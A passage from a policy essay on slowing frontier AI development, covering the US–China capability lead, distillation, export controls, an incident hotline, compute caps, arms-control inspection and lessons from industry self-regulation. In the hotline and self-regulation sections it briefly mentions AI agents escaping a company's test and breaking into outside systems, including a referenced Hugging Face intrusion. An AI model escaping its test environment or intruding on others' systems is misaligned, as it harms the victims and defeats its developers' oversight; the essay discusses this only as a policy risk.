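By then the leaders have made (1 − s)t months less progress than they would have at full speed, which equals L whatever s is. If the lead is six months and the leaders run at half speed, the followers draw level in 12 months and the frontier is delayed by six. The followers need 30 months to draw level if the leaders run at 80 per cent of full speed, and six if the leaders stop completely, but the delay is six months each time. If the leaders stay slow after that, the followers take over the frontier, and the world's best model is still only six months behind where it would have been. A government that wants to keep a two-month lead can delay the frontier by only four months.

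Amodei likewise says that a slowdown should be "limited by the lead" American companies hold over authoritarian regimes (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). But he also hoped to gain a year or two, which is more time than a six-month lead allows if the followers advance independently.

When the leaders slow down, followers slow down somewhat too, because they read the leaders' papers and train on the output of the leaders' models. If a share c of the followers' progress comes from the leaders, and the leaders slow to a fraction s of their normal pace, the followers' pace falls to 1 − c(1 − s). The leaders can then delay their own progress by L/(1 − c) before the followers catch up, rather than by L, their initial lead. Nobody has measured c, but a six-month lead would allow a delay of 12 months if the followers borrow half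 their progress, and 24 months if they borrow three quarters.

Borrowing also takes time. A follower that started six months behind and only copied would keep its old pace for six months while it worked through what the leaders had already released. It would then be where the leaders were when the slowdown began. If the leaders had been running at half speed, they would be three months' progress ahead, and the gap would stay at that size. So even a pure copier would narrow the gap, though it could never overtake the leaders.

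### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. Its earlier estimate was three months and seven points. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, the four-month figure is roughly a second estimate of China's lag.

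But Epoch likens those eight points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag is hard to measure in months partly because companies release models in jumps, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A follower's score usually falls between two of the leaders' scores, and an analyst can count from the model above, count from the one below, or fit a smooth line through them all. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November and GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, so Kimi was about five months behind counting from the model above and eight months behind counting from the one below.

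Assessments of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, differed more widely in July. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought it could bring China within "weeks" of the United States. Four days later, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a joint test by the American and British governments, while the top American models averaged 76.2. Chris McGuire, interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), took this to mean that China was about six months behind in cyber capabilities, and thought it was six to eight months behind overall.

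Other estimates are percentages. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and 10 to 15 per cent over the year before. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent in October. These figures can't go into the formula because models near the top of a test might take a week or a year to gain the last 3 per cent.

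| Estimate | What it compares | Lead | Time to close it at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Chinese and US models, capability index | 7 months (4 to 14) | 14 months (8 to 28) |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, same index | 4 months | 8 months |
| McGuire, July 2026 | Overall judgement | 6 to 8 months | 12 to 16 months |
| McGuire, from the US–UK test, July 2026 | Kimi K3, cyber capabilities | About 6 months | About 12 months |
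| Analysts quoted by Shen, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | "Weeks" | Perhaps two or three months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | Model performance | 6 per cent | Unknown |
| China Daily, October 2026 | Top models | About 3 per cent | Unknown |

An American lead of four to eight months seems the most defensible estimate. The government test deserves more weight than public leaderboards because companies can tune their models to tests they have seen, but the government test covered only one kind of ability. All these figures leave out unreleased models. By September, Anthropic had an internal model that scored higher on the company's own index than the model it released in November. Counting such models would add a month or two to the American lead, unless Chinese companies hold theirs back for as long.

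### Copying, chips and the followers' pace

The main method of borrowing is distillation, in which one company trains its model on another model's answers. McGuire describes Chinese companies sending American models hundreds of thousands or millions of queries, and notes that K3 often identifies itself as Claude. He thinks distillation can replace a significant part of training but not all of it, so c would be well above zero and below one.

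Indirect evidence also suggests borrowing. METR found that Anthropic had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025, yet McGuire judged in July that China was not falling further behind. Chinese companies probably sped up both by using AI in their own research and by having better models to copy.

Because of distillation, the stage of development that a company slows also matters. An outsider can query only a released model, so distillers would fall further behind if American companies delayed releases but not research. They would lose much less if the companies slowed research and released everything promptly.

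Export controls affect the rest of the followers' work by limiting their access to computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

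The followers' present pace already reflects today's controls, so only a change in those controls would alter the delay. If tighter controls cut that pace to a fraction f, the delay becomes L(1 − s)/(f − s). With a six-month lead (L = 6), leaders at half speed (s = 0.5) and followers at three quarters of their present pace (f = 0.75), the delay is 12 months. A complete stop by the leaders would gain only eight, so when tighter controls slow the followers, a moderate slowdown by the leaders gains more time than a pause. If looser limits on sales instead let the followers run 10 per cent faster than now, half speed gains only five months.

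Enforcement of export controls has gaps. The White House says Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips located in Thailand. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 H100s, about three times as many as a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations needs. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* raises the longer-term objection that strict controls encourage rivals to develop technology that may end up better than America's. If so, controls could lower f for several years and raise it afterwards, making them better suited to a short slowdown than a long one.

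Anthropic also has a commercial interest in chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which would hold back companies that offer cheaper alternatives to Claude. Shultz calls distillation a commercial concern that Amodei presents as a security threat. Distillation can be both, but a government should not rely on the company that would benefit to judge how large the threat is.

### Amodei's third step

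In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could spend six months of that lead making its systems safe. If the two countries were level, he said, the United States would have to fear both unsafe Chinese systems and Chinese domination, "a very bad dilemma where there are no options". A two-year lead is several times longer than today's. A quarter of a six-month lead, the same share, would be about six weeks, as long as Anthropic's current delay.

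The third step of his plan, coordination with authoritarian governments, is meant to escape that dilemma. In November Amodei restated it as seeking coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". He expects little from it soon. Shultz reports that in a television interview Amodei would say only that the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI in making biological weapons.

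The two halves of this policy conflict. Export controls let a Western slowdown last longer, but they also give Beijing a reason to see any limit as a way of keeping China behind. Chips could be offered to China in return for inspection, but Amodei has not proposed that trade.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what the United States is supposed to lead in. A better model doesn't by itself produce drones, which need minerals, factories and trained crews. He also warns that a very large American lead could provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent, since Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan first if they thought the lead was about to become permanent. His objection about drones is weaker for cyberattacks, because a better model can be used for them almost at once, without a factory.

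Jordan Ryan (2026) raises a different objection to the plan in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, which responds to Amodei's June proposal for democracies to coordinate regulation and share chips among themselves. An engineered disease or an escaped AI system would not stop at the coalition's borders, so Ryan thinks the rules must cover the places where the risk lies, and the countries expected to obey them must help write them. He wants a United Nations process on verification to begin before the next major leap in capability.

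A coalition can't inspect a data centre in a country that has refused to join. But a process designed to include nearly 200 countries could easily take longer than a lead of months would last. Negotiators spent a decade on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected it in 2001. Very few countries could soon train a frontier model, so an agreement on the pace of development could begin with two of them and leave the wider rules to a larger body.

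### What China says about slowing down

The Chinese government's first response was hostile. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition", and Beijing compared the calls for a slowdown to a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's feature on *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei had just written that a Chinese lead would pose grave danger to the world, so this was a predictable reply to the essay, and it doesn't show that China would refuse a limit that applied to both countries.

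Xi Jinping has sounded more cautious about AI than Trump has. During his visit to Washington in September, Xi said AI must develop under human control, whereas Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

A remark like Xi's doesn't commit China to a slower pace. A country that is behind also has less to gain from a joint slowdown than the leader does, because equal limits would keep it in second place. Washington could learn more from what Beijing would accept in return for slowing down, such as access to chips or a larger allowance for growth, than from another expression of concern.

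### The incident hotline

Trump's visit to Beijing in May had already brought AI into the two governments' talks. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* analysed the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for dialogue. Fudan University (2026) was more optimistic and called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

During Xi's return visit, the two governments made more specific commitments. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, in which Washington promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026". The American text refers throughout to "super intelligence" and the Chinese text to AI, although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set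 up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

A hotline could prevent a disastrous misunderstanding. Suppose AI agents escape from an American company's test and break into a Chinese power company. Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could persuade it otherwise. But Washington can only pass on what the company knows. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its own testing until several days after the victim had detected it.

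The announced commitments contain no limit on capability or computing power, no right of inspection and no definition of an incident. A Chinese or American company could double its rate of progress and neither government would have to report it. Amodei's November essay praised the hotline. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the dialogue to go further by drafting joint guidelines on rapid growth in capability and preparing ways to verify them. This slow work could at least begin before either side is ready to accept a limit.

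### A cap on data-centre capacity

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of additional data centres each may build. This limit would not require a measure of intelligence. Other countries could join and would be allowed to build more so that they could serve their own people.

The post models inspection on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries would declare their large data centres as they now declare nuclear sites, account for chips as they account for nuclear material, and admit inspectors, sometimes at short notice. A gigawatt is a far better unit than a benchmark point, because both sides define it the same way and the largest sites are visible from space.

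The weakness of capping electricity is that companies could still advance by improving their training methods or replacing old chips with more efficient ones. The post argues that recursive self-improvement depends heavily on massive new capacity. But METR found that growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, which is evidence against that argument.

The two countries would also start from very different positions. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China. If the United States had 50 gigawatts of capacity and China had five, a freeze would fix that ratio, which Beijing would be unlikely to accept. Washington would be unlikely to agree to let each country add five gigawatts, since that would double China's capacity and raise its own by only 10 per cent. Still, negotiators know how to bargain over such numbers,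 and a cap could supplement other limits by restraining the largest build-outs.

### How rivals came to accept inspectors in 1987

For decades the Soviet Union treated on-site inspection as licensed spying. Then, in December 1987, it signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with the United States. The treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them.

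Each side first listed its missiles, launchers and sites. Inspectors checked the lists and watched the destruction. They could return at short notice, initially up to 20 times a year. They named the site only after arriving in the country, and their hosts then had nine hours to get them there.

The hardest case was a factory at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its gates around the clock. They could measure any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile and X-ray its contents, but they could not walk freely through the factory. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. In March 1990, however, Soviet officials sent missiles out of the Votkinsk gate without the scan the Americans wanted, and the two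 governments had to settle the procedure.

This was tolerable because the inspections were reciprocal and the inspectors saw little. The United States had originally demanded inspections almost anywhere. When Moscow seemed willing to agree, American officials backed away from the demand, partly because intelligence agencies and defence contractors did not want Soviet inspectors in their own buildings. Under the final rules, each side learned whether a banned missile was leaving the plant and little else. The limit of zero also helped, because a single SS-20 proved a breach and nobody had to estimate a rate.

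An AI agreement could copy the missile ban's reciprocity and perhaps its gate inspections, with each country's inspectors posted at the other's largest data centres. But a model is harder to track than a 16-metre missile, because it is a file that a company can copy in minutes. Pacing also permits a limited amount of progress, so inspectors would have to measure that progress. The measurements that would show whether a country had kept to the limit, such as those from a training run's code, could teach a rival how to catch up. The closest equivalent to the missile ban would be a data centre that both sides agree to switch off, and neither country has offered one.

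The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, several years after it said the tests had begun, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed, had built large numbers of missiles in the forbidden range. It took about 30 years for a country outside the treaty to become a serious problem for the two signatories, but with AI it could take six months.

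### An agreement among American companies alone

Trump objects to any slowdown because the United States leads China and he wants to keep it that way. The more careful version of this argument is that if American companies give up six months of their lead now, they will not have those months later, when their models are more dangerous and each month of safety work matters more. Chinese companies would meanwhile reach the frontier, and if they kept publishing their models' weights, anyone with enough chips could remove the safeguards. While closed models are ahead, defenders can use them to find and repair software flaws before an open-weight model with the same skills appears, and a slowdown that closes the gap would take away that time.

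The most dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in American models, because those have been at the frontier since at least 2023. If American companies never use their lead to work on safety, it protects the public only from Chinese models, not from the more advanced American ones. To the extent that Chinese companies copy American models, slowing American development would slow them too. A verifiable slowdown would also require American companies to build working inspections, which any agreement with China will need. Beijing is unlikely to accept a limit that American companies have never tried.

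The second argument is stronger for a slowdown of a few months, but the first is stronger against one of a year or two. If the lead is four to eight months, a government that kept two months of it in reserve could allow a slowdown of two to six months, or somewhat more if copying is widespread. That is worth doing if the companies use the time for safety work and the agreement specifies in advance how small the lead can get before the slowdown ends.

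The lead would then have to be measured, and whoever measured it would control when the slowdown ended. A company eager to resume could cite the 3 per cent gap, while one willing to wait could cite seven months. The US–UK test of Kimi K3 is a better template because neither Moonshot nor its American competitors ran it, although one of the two governments that did has promised to win the race.

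## How other industries fared when they policed themselves

American nuclear utilities, chemical manufacturers, Boeing and molecular biologists have all done much of their own policing. The results ranged from a large improvement in safety to two crashes that killed 346 people.

### Nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but every utility with a reactor, even those that ran their plants well, then faced public hostility and new federal rules. By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the utilities oversee INPO but also gave it authority to press any of them to change, because they recognised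 that one utility's actions affect all the others.

The members helped write INPO's standards and promised to meet them. Roughly every two years, INPO staff and engineers on loan from other utilities spend about two weeks at each plant, and INPO grades it from 1 to 5. The public doesn't see the grades, but INPO has discussed them at private meetings of the members' chief executives. Federal rules require operators to carry about $1 billion of property insurance, and the utilities' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and charges less for plants with good grades.

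INPO can't close a plant, but the NRC can. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who wrote the standard book on INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, INPO criticised the management privately for years with little effect. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's complaints helped to force out the company's top executives only after that shutdown.

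The American nuclear industry's record since then is impressive. In 1980 the typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times per 7,000 hours of operation, or roughly a year's running. Two decades later the typical number was zero. Reactors produced 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced around 90 per cent since the early 2000s. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979.

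It is hard to know how much of this to credit to INPO. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC tightened its own rules at the same time, and operators gained experience. Financial incentives mattered too. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that plants sold into deregulated electricity markets raised their output by about 10 per cent.

The NRC also had critics. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the Project on Government Oversight complained of a "pro-industry tilt" and of high-priority safety issues that had stayed open for nearly 20 years. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it, and the NRC had let the plant postpone an inspection, partly to spare its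 owner the expense.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Chemical companies also shared a bad reputation. A leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash found that such codes appear where citizens and governments think an industry lacks self-control or is inherently unsafe.

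The association wrote more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox note that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to verify it. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had expelled none by the time King and Lenox wrote, partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors may impose on each other.

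King and Lenox tested the programme using the toxic emissions data that federal law required manufacturers to report. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by the smallest spill that companies legally had to report, so a pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold counted as much as 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then compared each plant's emissions with their estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit.

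Members polluted more than similar companies when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that membership didn't help. The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could truthfully advertise large reductions that its programme had not measurably caused.

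Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published two studies of the programme in 2013. One covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that members' plants emitted about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. It used the characteristics of each company's other plants to correct for the kind of company that joins. The other study used a similar method and found that membership reduced accidents by about 69 per cent. Both results depend on the statistical correction, but the contrast makes sense, because an explosion makes the news and damages the whole industry, whereas few people notice a plant that cuts its emissions a little less than it could.

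The association later toughened the programme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes an industry representative saying that the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Basta describes compliance and auditing as mandatory. These changes came after the years covered by both pollution studies, so their findings apply to the version without outside checks.

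### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for American aircraft but has long let manufacturers do much of the checking, because they have more engineers and know their designs better. Boeing's "authorized representatives" were Boeing employees who decided on the FAA's behalf whether a design met the rules. The FAA was supposed to review the novel and safety-critical items itself.

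According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 per cent. At the time, Boeing was under heavy pressure to catch up with a new Airbus model.

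The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on both flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to it and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing had no duty to tell the FAA about this test and didn't. In 2016 an authorized representative raised concerns inside the company about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, but did not pass them on to the FAA. That November, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered an internal Boeing survey said they had experienced "undue pressure".

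The FAA could punish Boeing, but its penalties were tiny compared with the company's profits. In 2015 it settled 13 enforcement investigations for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if Boeing broke the terms. The initial payment was about 0.015 per cent of the more than $80 billion in gross profit Boeing made during the years when most of the violations occurred. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour.

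Democratic staff wrote the committee's harsh report, but its delegation figures come from the Transportation Department's inspector general and its survey from Boeing. The report also records that American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, when delegation was widely used. Flying can stay very safe for years under delegation, which may be why few people worried about it.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA must approve each of their employees who acts on its behalf. The law forbids managers to interfere with those employees. Before delegating work on critical features, the FAA must review the assumptions about how pilots will react. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing's reorganised unit was better but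 still left room for retaliation, for example through pay and the order of layoffs.

A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The FAA then capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, and raised the cap to 42 in October 2025 after reviewing the production line. The FAA thus slowed a leading manufacturer until its safety improved, but it acted after the failure, and it limited the number of aircraft, which is easy to count.

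### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, and some of them feared they might create a new disease. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* says only that no violations are known, which is the better-supported claim because nobody was inspecting laboratories.

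The pause lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, matched to the estimated risk. Most work could resume under these safeguards, but the scientists kept deferring the riskiest experiments, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

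The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, then turned the scientists' advice into rules. NIH (1976) announced that from 23 June 1976 the guidelines would govern its own laboratories and everyone it funded. Local committees reviewed experiments, and NIH could withhold grants. But according to *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, no law let the government make private companies comply, though it could offer them faster patent processing if they did. Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that most companies chose to follow the guidelines anyway. NIH later required any institution with NIH support for such research to follow the rules in its privately funded projects too, as NIH (2002) reminded researchers.

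Cook-Deegan knows of two breaches of the guidelines. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the rat insulin gene, used carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the resulting bacteria, repeated the work with a certified carrier and announced their success in May without mentioning the breach. A reporter for *Science* revealed it in September, more than six months after the experiment. The university and NIH took no further action. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without the required approval. He lost his department chairmanship and several grants.

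NIH loosened the rules as no evidence of danger appeared. In 1981 it exempted research using the standard laboratory strain of bacteria, which accounted for about 80 per cent of all studies. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists would probably have broken heavier or less flexible rules more often, and compares scientists under the moratorium to racing drivers who hold their positions for a few laps but would not accept "a permanent governor on the engine".

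### What separated success from failure

| | INPO | Responsible Care, 1990s | Boeing before 2020 | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rules | Utilities and INPO staff; the NRC had its own | The trade association | The FAA | Scientists, then NIH |
| Who checked | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | Each company, on itself | Mostly Boeing employees | Nobody at first, then local committees and NIH |
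| Sanction | Peer pressure, insurance costs, closure by the NRC | Expulsion, never used | Refusal of approval; small fines | Reputation, then loss of grants |
| What was measured | How well each plant ran | Management practices adopted | Compliance with design rules | Containment for each type of experiment |
| What happened | Large safety gains, with several possible causes | Fewer accidents but no faster fall in pollution | Two crashes, 346 deaths | No known breach of the pause, two of the later rules |

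In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King finds that effective programmes draw on outside coercion, have impartial checks and include a way to revise the rules. The four cases support his findings, and suggest that it also matters who suffers when a member fails and whether members compete over what they are restraining.

A nuclear accident hurts the reputation of every utility that owns a reactor, and American law also makes them share the financial cost. If damages exceed the insurance of the plant that caused them, every reactor owner must contribute, up to about $160 million per reactor. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that a whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. This is only partly true of frontier AI. The Hugging Face incident strengthened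 the case for regulating every frontier company, and a catastrophe would hurt all of them. But after a smaller accident at OpenAI, customers could move to Claude the same day, so Anthropic might gain. Congress could change that by creating a pool like the nuclear one. If five companies had to split all uninsured damages equally, an accident at one that caused $20 billion in uninsured damages would cost each of the other four $4 billion, so each company would have a strong reason to demand inspections of the rest.

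Utilities also had little reason to keep other utilities' engineers out. In INPO's early decades most of them had local monopolies and regulated prices, so a better-run plant in Ohio took no customers from one in Georgia. This condition is almost entirely absent in frontier AI, where companies sell to the same customers and their training methods are among their most valuable secrets. An AI version of INPO could not borrow OpenAI's engineers to inspect Anthropic without exposing those secrets and inviting antitrust trouble. Boeing's race with Airbus and the San Francisco laboratory's race for the insulin gene both suggest that rules are hardest to uphold where competition is fiercest.

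Outsiders also need to be able to see a breach. Reactor shutdowns are easy to count, and federal emissions reports let two academics show that Responsible Care was not working. But MCAS stayed hidden until people had died. At frontier companies, outsiders may notice when an agent breaks into their own systems, as Hugging Face did, but they can't see a company using a forbidden model for research. The San Francisco breach stayed secret for longer than the three months allowed in the earlier repeated-game example, even among academics who publish their results.

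Each of the four industries had an outside body above it, but these bodies varied in their power and willingness to punish. The NRC closed a plant and NIH cut grants, while the FAA had the legal power to stop Boeing but deferred to it. The US government showed with Fable 5 that it can take a model off the market, though it has its own reasons to want AI developed quickly. Cutting grants would be a weak punishment for frontier companies because they don't depend on public money. Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon contract is worth at most about 0.3 per cent of a year's revenue at the company's August rate. Insurance might work better if a law required large coverage, but the evidence is thin because insurers have little experience of pricing AI catastrophes.

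Independent checking is the condition that frontier AI comes closest to meeting, at least at Anthropic. Unlike Boeing's representatives, METR's staff are not on the payroll of the company they check. But evaluators still rely on company employees, and OpenAI's dismissals gave such employees a reason to be cautious. The 2020 aviation law requires companies to disclose safety-critical information, which offers a model. Under a similar rule, a frontier AI company would have to report an alarming test result even if no evaluator asked for it.

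Advocates of pacing should worry most that neither INPO's members nor the biologists held back their own progress for years at a large and lasting loss. INPO's standards mostly paid for themselves, because a reactor that shuts down less often sells more electricity. The biologists gave up seven months and then went back to work under rules that soon loosened. The FAA's cap on Boeing comes closer to a sustained sacrifice, but the regulator imposed it.

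### How much four cases can prove

The well-known cases may be a biased sample, since the quiet successes and failures of self-policing get less attention. Four cases are also too few to test the explanation, because five conditions that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations. INPO and Responsible Care differed in their regulator, membership and amount of competition, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. King and Lenox concede a similar limit in their own work, which covers thousands of plants but only one programme.

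The objection is right about the list as a whole, which can't show that meeting four of the five conditions is enough. But some of the conditions are supported by more than the contrast between industries. The chemical studies compare members with non-members, and the difference between accidents and pollution arose within one programme. In 2003, Lenox and Nash compared four trade associations' programmes and found that dirtier companies tended to join Responsible Care, while the forest industry's programme, whose association had expelled members, attracted cleaner ones. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2010 that American companies that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them closely. The Gujarat experiment directly tested the effect of auditors' independence by assigning auditors at random.

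These studies support outside checks and penalties well. The evidence is weaker on shared liability and on competition, where it comes mostly from INPO's history. It is weakest on the restraint the AI companies are proposing, because none of these studies covers rivals who agreed to improve their main product more slowly.
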